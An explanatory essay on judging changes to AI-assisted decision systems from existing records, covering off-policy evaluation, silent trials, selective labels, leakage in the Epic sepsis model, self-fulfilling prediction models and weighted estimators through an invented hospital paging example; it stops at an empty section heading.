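# Learning from a running AI-assisted system before changing it: logs, silent runs, replay and natural experiments

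## What can be learned from a system without disturbing it

Hospitals, courts, online platforms and AI laboratories run systems in which software advises or acts and people respond. The people in charge of such a system often want to change it, and they usually have many records from its ordinary use. Epidemiologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to use such records to judge a proposed change before it affects anyone.

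In an invented example, a hospital uses software that computes a risk score from each ward patient's vital signs and blood results, and pages a nurse according to a rule based on that score. The hospital is considering a different paging rule. It wants to know whether patients would do better under the new rule before switching, because the change could harm them.

A *policy* is a rule, fixed or partly random, that says which action the tool takes in each situation. Here the situation is what the tool has on record about a patient at that moment, and the action is to page or not to page. The *logging policy* is the rule in force when the hospital made its records, and the *target policy* is the proposed rule whose results the hospital wants to predict. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if the hospital followed it for everyone in the population. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy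 Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) writes a policy as π(a | x), the probability of action a in situation x, and its value as V(π) = E[R], the expected outcome R when situations arise as they normally do and the tool follows π. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating V for the target policy from data recorded under a different policy.

The *propensity* of an action is the probability that the logging policy took it in a given situation. Propensities are all zero or one if a tool pages strictly by score, but can fall in between if it makes some choices at random. *Overlap* holds when the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take in the same situation. It fails, for example, for any kind of patient for whom the new rule would page but the old rule never did.

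Even with overlap, each record holds only the outcome of the action the tool took. If the tool paged and the patient recovered, nobody can know how that patient would have done without the page. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates this with an imaginary patient, Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new operation. Her doctors see only the first outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes such logged data as biased, because most rows record actions the old system favoured, and incomplete, because there is no feedback on the other actions.

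An average over many patients is easier to estimate than what would have happened to Joyce otherwise. If paged and unpaged patients are alike in every way that matters, the outcomes of one group can stand in for the missing outcomes of the other, but often they aren't alike. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells a well-known comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had given it mostly to people with small stones, who tend to do well with either treatment.

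That study recorded stone size, so analysts could split the table by size and see the reversal. *Hidden confounding* is the same problem when the factor that influenced both the action and the outcome wasn't recorded, so analysts can't split the data by it. Suppose nurses in the invented hospital can also trigger a page by hand, and do so when a patient looks grey and frightened, but nobody records how the patient looked. Paged patients will then have worse outcomes on average than analysts would expect from their recorded data, and paging will look less useful than it is.

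### Three questions

It helps to distinguish what the system does now, what a new version would output, and what would happen to people if the hospital used the new version. Learning each requires stronger assumptions than the one before. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) similarly divides data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, or predicting how things would have gone had the world been different.

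Describing the present system is mostly counting: how many pages went out last month, how long nurses took to answer, how many of the patients went to intensive care. The counts are right if the log is complete and its fields mean what the analysts think they mean, but neither is guaranteed. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) gives the example of an automated pipeline that discards records with missing entries and so silently changes which population the numbers cover.

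To find out what the new rule would output, the hospital runs it on patients' data and lists the pages it would send. This requires no data on patients' outcomes. It does require the extra assumption that the inputs resemble those the new version will receive in use, and that the test feeds them in the same way as the ward would. That is a small assumption for a paging rule but a bigger one for a chatbot, because a chatbot's replies shape what the user types next. OpenAI tests unreleased models by having them write the next reply in past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that this method holds the earlier conversation fixed and may miss how user and model adapt to each other.

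Predicting what would happen to patients is much harder. The hospital needs overlap and the absence of hidden confounding. It also needs consistency, which in Douglas and colleagues' version means that the outcome in each case depends only on the action taken in that case. They think this is reasonable for a single recommendation slot on a home page but doubtful for a social network. It is also doubtful on a ward, because a nurse who is answering one page can't be at another bedside. The prediction also requires nurses to keep responding as they did when the hospital made the records. They may respond more slowly to a rule that pages twice as often, and the hospital can't learn this from logs of the quieter rule.

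People often confuse the last two questions because an accurate model seems useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only patients with a good forecast, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. These patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's measured ability to distinguish long survivors from short ones stays as high or improves.

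The gap also appears outside medicine. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on ad placement for the Bing search engine, considered a change that would probably have made click predictions more accurate. It would also have lowered the estimates for the second ad on commercial searches, pushing many of those ads into the less visible sidebar. They expected the more accurate model to bring fewer clicks and less money, but added that unknown confounders could reverse that conclusion.

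Some questions can't be answered with any amount of logged data or computing power, as a short proof by Sosa and Betancourt shows. In one version of the ward, pages help patients. In another, pages do nothing, but nurses tend to request them for patients who would have recovered anyway. Both versions could produce records with the same distribution, even though the true value of the new rule differs between them by some amount Δ. Given enough records, an estimator that converges to the true value in both versions would have to land within less than Δ/2 of each value with probability close to one. Because the data have the same distribution in both versions, so do the estimates. But the two ranges don't overlap, so the probabilities of landing in them can't add up to more than one, and no such estimator can exist.

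Only information from outside the log, such as a randomised comparison or knowledge of why nurses page, can tell the two wards apart. For the same reason, Hernán and colleagues hold that no algorithm can quantify the accuracy of a causal inference from observational data. Checking a causal estimate would require the outcome that nobody saw, whereas a prediction can be checked against what happened.

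### From reading logs to running a trial

The available methods differ in how much they disturb the running system. From least to most:

1. Reading logs. Analysts study records that already exist, and the ward carries on as before.
2. Using a *natural experiment*, a feature of ordinary operation, such as a cut-off or a phased roll-out, that separates otherwise similar cases. If the tool reached one wing a month before the other because of the cabling, the hospital has a comparison it never planned. Any disturbance lies in the past.
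3. Running a *silent trial*. The new model works on live inputs while the hospital hides its outputs from the people who decide. This adds software to a live data feed, which can cause technical trouble, but no nurse acts on it.
4. *Replay*, which means feeding recorded inputs to the new version and examining what it would have done.
5. Adding a little randomisation. Where nobody knows whether a page helps, the tool now and then lets chance decide. Some patients do get different care as a result.
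6. Holding a *randomised trial*, a study that assigns the change by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck. Online versions go by the name of A/B tests.

Replay ranks here as more disturbing than a silent trial because some software acts on the world when it runs. That order is debatable, since replaying a paging rule on a separate computer disturbs the ward less than a silent trial does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it potentially dangerous to rerun coding agents with access to real tools, and describes having another model imitate the tools' responses.

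Disturbing a system more does not always produce stronger evidence. A good natural experiment can provide evidence about what happens to people without changing the system, while a silent trial takes more setting up and shows only the system's outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of diagnostic software, points out that silent running can test accuracy, reliability and speed on incoming cases but cannot directly show that pathologists' workload falls, since no pathologist has seen the results.

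Published plans for medical AI nevertheless follow roughly this order. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* proposes five stages: past records at the developers' own institutions, data from several other institutions, silent running, tests of how staff cope with the alerts, and finally a randomised trial or phased introduction. According to the paper, only the final stage is well suited to finding out whether acting on the predictions changes outcomes.

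Adding randomisation resembles a small trial, and it can be very small if the designers choose the right options to randomise among. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that favoured the ten best. A logging policy that randomised among the ten items with the highest estimated appeal gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as uniform randomisation over all 10,000 items gave from 100,000. This reduction depends on knowing roughly which items the target policy will favour. They show that uniform randomisation is the best protection against the worst case when designers know neither this nor which items people like.

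### Why start with the records, and what it costs

The main argument for passive methods is that they expose nobody to an untested change. When a British health service trust evaluated software that flags abnormalities on chest X-rays, it first ran the system in what it called shadow mode, in which radiologists could not see the outputs and patients' care did not change. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, this removed the risk that staff would rely too heavily on the software or that its errors would delay care.

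Mistakes at this stage are also easy to correct. An analyst who joins the wrong tables can fix the join and rerun the analysis. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, cite a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants that performed worse in a silent trial because the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format differed from those in its development data. They add that examining the populations beforehand would have saved some time even in the silent trial.

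Sometimes there is no alternative to learning from existing records. Hernán and colleagues describe randomised designs as often infeasible, untimely or unethical in the complex systems that health and social scientists study. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment when a trial may be too slow, too expensive or ethically problematic. Records of past treatment are then the best evidence available. Online companies have a milder version of the problem. Bottou and colleagues say that a controlled experiment on an ad system requires fully implementing the change and typically takes a couple of months, which is too slow for sifting early ideas.

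But delaying a change also prolongs any harm the present system does. If the old paging rule misses patients who are getting worse, it will keep missing them while the analysts check timestamps. Waiting can harm those patients, even though it may seem neutral because it requires no decision.

Studying records also raises privacy questions, even when the study does not affect anyone's care. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a proposed framework for ethics boards, lists consent and fair representation among the risks to people whose data are used in the early stages of a project, and treats privacy protection alone as insufficient. Protecting privacy can also limit the evidence. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, only from users who allow such use, and excluded temporary chats and business accounts, among others.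 Their rates therefore best describe the kinds of conversations they included. OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that outsiders generally cannot access such conversations to check the results.

The most serious risk is false reassurance. A generation of doctors and medical researchers believed that hormone therapy after menopause reduced the risk of heart disease, and Hernán and colleagues trace the belief to analyses that departed from basic causal considerations. A wrong estimate from logs exposes no patients to harm while the analysis runs, but if the hospital switches every ward at once because of it, all the patients are exposed to the error and no comparison group remains to reveal it. Monitoring the tool's accuracy afterwards may not reveal it either, as accuracy would have looked fine in the radiotherapy example.

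## Checking what the logs record and what the present system has already altered

"A more sensitive paging rule" is too vague to test. To define the comparison, the hospital's analysts need to write down the old rule, the new rule, what would stay the same, and the outcome they care about. They should do this before looking at any results, because someone who picks the outcome afterwards can usually find one that improved.

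In the invented hospital, the tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The old rule pages a nurse for every score of 60 or more and for no score below 40. Paging for everyone in between would overwhelm the nurses, so from 40 to 59 the software pages for one patient in five, chosen at random. The new rule would page for every score of 50 or more and no others. The outcome is death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 48 hours. For simplicity, the analysts count only the decision made at the first score of each stay. Their log covers 10,000 stays: 7,000 with a first score below 40, 1,000 from 40 to 49, 1,000 from 50 to 59, and 1,000 at 60 or above. The old rule therefore sent about 1,400 pages, and the new one would have sent 2,000.

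### What the log must hold

With the comparison written down, the analysts can check whether the log holds what they need for it.

| Item | In the paging tool | What the hospital can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation at the moment of decision | Vital signs, blood results and score available at that minute | Work out what the new rule would have done, or compare similar patients |
| Software's recommendation | Page or no page | Tell a bad rule from a good rule that staff ignored |
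| Person's actual action | Whether a nurse came, and whether anyone paged by hand | Know which action the outcome followed |
| Propensity | 1, 0.2 or 0, depending on the score | Reweight the records to stand for another rule, unless analysts can reconstruct the number |
| Software version | Version of the score and of the paging rule | Tell a change in the patients from a change in the software |
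| Time stamps | When each value reached the software, when the page went out, when the nurse arrived | Tell what came before the decision from what followed it |
| Later outcomes | Deaths and transfers for every patient, including those who moved to another hospital | Estimate the value of any policy |

Analysts can easily confuse what the software recommended with what staff did. A nurse may ignore a page, or may page a colleague by hand about a patient the lottery did not select. If the log has a single field called "paged", the analysts will be studying an unknown mixture of the software's rule and the nurses' judgement. Advertising platforms have a similar gap when they don't log everything that went into an auction.

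Saving the propensity when the system makes a choice takes almost no extra work, since the software already needs that probability to choose at random. Recovering it a year later requires the old code and its settings. Without them, analysts have to estimate it from the records, which works only if the records include whatever influenced the choice.

To catch a bad log early, the analysts can recompute the score from the stored inputs for a couple of hundred records and compare it with the stored score. If the two differ, the stored inputs aren't the ones the software used. The analysts can also check the lottery by counting pages. With 2,000 patients in the middle band and a one-in-five chance, they should find about 400 pages, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 18. A count of 410 is unremarkable, but 520 would mean that something besides the lottery was sending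 pages.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A log can pass all these checks and still lack outcomes for a large part of the population, because the decision can determine whether anyone learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem and used bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

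The paging hospital largely avoids this problem because it records deaths and transfers for every patient. It would have had the problem if it had chosen "confirmed infection" as its outcome. The laboratory can confirm an infection only if someone takes a blood sample for culture, and nurses will take more samples from patients after a page about them. The log would then show more confirmed infections among paged patients than unpaged ones, even if infection were equally common in both groups.

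Outcomes often exist for only some of the people a system assesses. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending algorithms in which tests on only approved applicants gave a systematically misleading picture of accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they asked whether machine learning could improve on judges' bail decisions. Detained defendants may differ from released defendants with the same age, charge and record, because the judge may have detained someone over something that came up in court and never reached the file. Because of this hidden confounding, assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike does not reliably solve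 the problem.

*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a way around this called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 80 of 100, and 14 of those 80 fail to appear. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and removes the ten whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are on file. If 11 of them failed to appear, the algorithm has done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, and the analyst has not had to guess what detained defendants would have done.

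The method works only if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and the judges differ in leniency. It can't assess a rule that would release 95 of 100 defendants, because no judge was that lenient. If the most lenient judge heard few cases, the estimate will be noisy. The ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained also stay detained in the calculation, even if the algorithm would have released some of them, so the method tests the algorithm and the lenient judge together.

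*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) reports that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even when the records include everything that influenced the decision. This can happen when people always choose the same action for some kind of case, so that overlap fails. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier proofs that the results of the other actions can't be inferred from such data. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in the missing results with the experts' own verdict where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the agreement comes from expertise, but if it comes from a shared prejudice, the filled-in data will contain that prejudice.

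Doctors who forecast recovery from brain injury also make treatment decisions that determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies the usual accuracy measures to patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened and treats them as imperfect.

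The alternative is to report a range. The stricter judge detained 20 people. Had that judge released everyone, between 14 and 34 of 100 would have failed to appear, and the file alone can't narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges for cases in which the decision-maker may know more than the algorithm. It derives single figures only under the assumptions of overlap and of no unrecorded reason for the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives ranges for tail risk, the average loss among the worst cases, and adds a way to rank which missing outcomes would narrow the range most for their cost. A lender could use such a ranking to choose a few borderline applicants to approve and learn from. Ranges are less satisfying than contraction's clean comparison, but they don't depend on a court having lenient judges.

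### How treatment leaks into the inputs

The present system can also alter a model's inputs. The clearest evidence comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

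In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the first version on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model produced a score every 20 minutes. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A team had first checked by hand that their software was finding these orders correctly.

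| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the formal sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The leak occurs when the model's score reflects a doctor's earlier decision. For example, a doctor suspects an infection at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the health record, where the model uses it as an input, and the score rises at 2:20. At 2:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary evaluation counts this as a correct warning 35 minutes ahead, although the doctor suspected the infection before the score rose. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria, and the median antibiotic order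 came 55 minutes before.

Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because less information of every kind is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Taking each patient's highest score may also count against Epic's model, since patients without sepsis often stayed for days and had many chances to reach a high score, while half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours. Still, on this evidence, the first version gave Michigan's clinicians little warning that they did not already have.

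Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis; at Michigan, this restriction lowered it from 0.82 to 0.80. The first version, run silently for comparison, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version still uses medications and procedures as inputs, according to *Performance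 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, but Wong's result suggests that its accuracy depends far less than the first version's on doctors having acted first.

Selective labels are a problem here too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians missed a case, the study counted the patient as free of sepsis and any alert for that patient as a false alarm. The new version's alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later confirmed it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Neither they nor Kamran's team measured whether the alerts helped patients.

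At the paging hospital, analysts mostly need to check the time stamps. A blood sample taken at nine may yield a result at ten past ten. If the log files the result under nine o'clock, an analyst will test the new rule with information that nobody had at nine. The log should therefore record when each value reached the software. The analysts should also look for inputs that staff produce because they are worried about a patient. If nurses measure blood pressure more often in patients who look ill, a score that counts recent measurements partly measures the nurses' concern.

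### Accurate predictions that do harm

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to test it. In the harmful case that van Amsterdam and colleagues imagined, a cancer centre stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor forecast. In an example with invented numbers, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not improve survival in the first group, but it doubles six-month survival in the second, from 20% to 40%.

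| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model makes only two forecasts, good for slow-growing tumours and bad for fast-growing ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the appendix to their preprint that the AUROC of such a model is the average of the share of survivors who had a good forecast and the share of deaths that followed a bad one. Before the change, both shares are 60 of 100, so the AUROC is 0.60. Afterwards they are 60 of 80 (0.75) and 80 of 120 (0.67), so the model's measured accuracy rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

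Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. If the treatment never makes the outcome less likely for either group, and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is harmful if doctors used to treat everyone, because some people lose a treatment that was helping them, but not if doctors used to treat no one, because then some people gain the treatment and no one loses it. The model's accuracy on past data makes no difference to either result. In simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without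 extreme treatment effects.

A paging tool that helps patients can also make its risk score look less accurate. Suppose that before the tool arrived, 20 of 100 high-scoring patients and 5 of 100 low-scoring patients died or went to intensive care. If paging for the high scorers halves those outcomes among them to 10, the AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.59, because the two groups' outcomes now differ less. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might then switch off a tool that was saving lives.

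Calibration is the other common measure. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after people start using it, then using it didn't change the outcome. Being calibrated both times means that the forecast for each group equals that group's average outcome under both the old policy and the new one. The two averages are therefore equal, so either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment had no effect.

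They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is a bit too strong if the treatment has drawbacks that the measured outcome leaves out. If radiotherapy had not improved anyone's survival, a model that led doctors to stop giving it would have stayed calibrated and spared people the side effects. The theorem also depends on having one forecast per group. In a model with many inputs, some patients with the same forecast may gain while others lose, and these effects can cancel out.

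In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But people usually respond to poor calibration by updating the model. Refitted to the new records, it would predict 20% and be well calibrated again, with a higher AUROC than it had at the start. The new records would even seem to justify withholding radiotherapy, since so few patients with fast-growing tumours now survive.

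*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a hospital uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, including people who have had stem-cell transplants. ECMO may later improve enough to save these patients, but nobody would notice, because none of them receive it.

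### What to monitor instead

Van Amsterdam and colleagues want monitoring to focus on the treatment people receive and how they fare. They found that the guidance they reviewed from American and European medicines regulators dealt mainly with predictive performance. On the ward, this would mean recording, each month and for each score band, how many patients triggered a page, how quickly a nurse came, what treatment followed, and how many patients died or went to intensive care. The hospital should choose the patient groups to track in advance, including groups defined by characteristics the model doesn't use as inputs, because worse outcomes in one group may not show in the average.

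Comparing outcomes before and after a change cannot by itself show that the change caused the difference. If deaths fall in the month when the new rule starts, the cause may be the rule, the end of the flu season or a new consultant. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

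The paging hospital already has a small version of such a trial. For patients with scores from 40 to 59, its software decides at random whether to send a page, so each month the analysts can compare patients assigned a page with those who weren't. They should group patients by this assignment, even when a nurse later paged by hand for someone assigned no page, because only the assignment was random. If the patients assigned a page stop doing better, the hospital has reason to suspect that pages no longer help in that score range, regardless of the AUROC. The proposed rule would end this comparison, since everyone from 50 to 59 would get a page and no one from 40 to 49 would.

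## Estimating how a different policy would have done

When a tool sometimes pages at random, analysts can use its log both to check whether pages help and to estimate the value of a rule that the hospital has never used. For a simpler example than the log of 10,000 stays, suppose that before the hospital adopted its present rule, it ran a pilot with 1,000 patients in which the tool sorted people only into high and low risk. The tool paged for each high-risk patient with probability 0.75 and for each low-risk patient with probability 0.25. A good outcome means that the patient neither died nor made an unplanned move to intensive care within 48 hours.

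| | Paged | Good outcomes | Not paged | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (400) | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Low risk (600) | 150 | 135 (90%) | 450 | 396 (88%) |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 375 (83.3%) | 550 | 456 (82.9%) |

In all, 831 patients did well, so the estimated value of the pilot's policy is 0.831. Among high-risk patients, those with a page did 20 percentage points better than those without, and among low-risk patients they did 2 points better. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average effect is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2 points. The gap in the bottom row is only 0.4 points because the tool sent most of its pages to patients who were already at high risk. This is the same problem as in the kidney-stone example, with risk in place of stone size.

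The hospital now wants to know the value of a rule that pages for every high-risk patient and no low-risk patient. This target policy would send 400 pages instead of 450.

### Matching and weighting

The simplest approach is to keep only the patients for whom the pilot happened to do what the new rule would have done. These are the 300 high-risk patients with a page and the 450 low-risk patients without one. Of these 750 patients, 636 did well, a rate of 0.848.

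Li, Chu and colleagues tested this idea on the news panel of Yahoo!'s front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). They had first sketched it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo! showed some visitors articles picked at random from a pool of about 20, which produced about 40 million records. The researchers kept a visit only if the policy under test would have shown the article that the visitor saw. They called the method replay, though it needs recorded outcomes as well as recorded inputs.

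The same policy was also choosing articles for other visitors during those ten days, so the team could compare its estimates with live results. The estimated and live click rates were very close every day. This was not guaranteed, because the proof that the method is unbiased assumes independent visits, while real people come back and may tire of an article they have already seen. The team dealt with this by counting repeated views of one article as a single visit. A bigger drawback is that, with 20 articles to choose from, the method discards about 19 of every 20 records.

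Plain matching worked on the ward only because the pilot had the same chance, 0.75, of agreeing with the new rule in both risk groups. It fails for a rule that pages for every patient. Only the 450 patients with a page match that rule, and 83.3% of them did well, but two-thirds of them are high-risk, compared with 40% of the ward. To correct this, analysts can weight each matching patient by 1 divided by the chance that the tool would page for that patient. The 240 good outcomes among paged high-risk patients become 240/0.75 = 320, and the 135 among paged low-risk patients become 135/0.25 = 540. The estimate for paging for everyone is (320 + 540)/1,000, or 0.860.

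This method is *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), and statisticians also know it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952. With π₀ for the logging policy, π for the target policy, and rᵢ for the outcome of case i, the formula is

V̂(IPS) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

The weighting works because the logging policy takes action a in situation x with probability π₀(a | x), and multiplying this by the weight gives π(a | x). On average, each action then counts as often as the target policy would take it. For the rule that pages only for high-risk patients, the weight is 1/0.75 if the tool did what the rule would do and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is (240/0.75 + 396/0.75)/1,000 = 0.848.

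This calculation is right on average only if there is overlap and no hidden confounding, both of which the pilot's lottery ensures. Nurses must also respond to pages as they did in the pilot. The estimate of 0.860 for paging everyone is therefore hard to believe, because the number of pages would more than double. Paging only for high-risk patients would produce slightly fewer pages than the pilot did, so the estimate of 0.848 for that rule is more credible.

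Bottou and colleagues checked weighted estimates against live traffic at Bing. They randomised a threshold that determines which ads appear prominently and which go to the sidebar. For each page view, the software multiplied the threshold by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From 22 million pages collected over five weeks, the team estimated how other thresholds would have affected clicks, revenue and the number of prominent ads. A separate stream of traffic ran at the same time with thresholds about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation itself slightly raised the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

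The team could also reuse the log to answer other questions, such as what would happen if the threshold varied with the type of search. But because they randomised single page views, their estimates leave out how users and advertisers adapt to a change over several weeks.

### When a few cases carry too much weight

Weighted estimates can be right on average and still be far off for a particular log. The proposed rule would page for scores from 50 to 59, where the present tool pages one patient in five. In the hospital's log of 10,000 stays, about 200 paged patients therefore represent all 1,000 in that range, each with a weight of 5. One more death among those 200 changes the estimate as much as five more deaths among patients with scores below 40.

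The usual remedies reduce this variance by accepting some bias. Bottou and colleagues ignored records with very large weights and used the known range of the outcome to bound how much leaving them out could change the estimate. They got consistent results by setting the cut-off at the fifth-largest weight in the data. Taufiq describes a related approach that replaces the weighted outcome with a model's prediction wherever the weight is large.

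Even with moderate weights, chance can affect the estimate. Suppose the lottery in the pilot had selected 310 high-risk patients instead of 300, a difference of little more than one standard deviation, and 80% of them had done well, as before. The IPS estimate for the new rule would rise from 0.848 to 0.859, although pages worked no better. The estimated share of bad outcomes would be 0.155, so the good and bad shares would add up to 101% of patients.

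*Self-normalised* inverse propensity scoring (SNIPS) avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

V̂(SNIPS) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

With 310 pages, SNIPS gives 0.847, and the estimated rates of good and bad outcomes add up to 100%. In the original pilot, the weights sum to exactly 1,000, so SNIPS and IPS agree. Swaminathan and Joachims point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that a SNIPS estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes. It has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

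They also recommend checking the average weight, which should be close to 1. This is especially useful if analysts use a computer to search thousands of rules for the one with the lowest estimated death rate. Under IPS, the search could select a rule that differs from the logged decision for every patient. All the weights would then be zero, and so would the estimated death rate, but analysts could detect the problem because the average weight would be zero instead of close to 1.

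Self-normalising can reduce variance by much more than it increases squared bias. In tests with rankings of 14 items, *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that it cut the variance of one weighting estimator from 314 to 6.5 and raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0.

It is possible to do better still. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, studies an estimator that subtracts a fixed number β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

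V̂ = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − β).

Jeunen proves that in large logs SNIPS behaves like this estimator with β equal to the target policy's value, which usually isn't the best β. The best β is the covariance of w and wr divided by the variance of w. With a large enough log, its error is never larger than that of SNIPS. In the pilot it would not improve on SNIPS, because every weight is either 0 or 1/0.75, which makes the best β equal to the policy's value. Jeunen still considers SNIPS a convenient default for very small logs.

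### Adding a model of the outcomes

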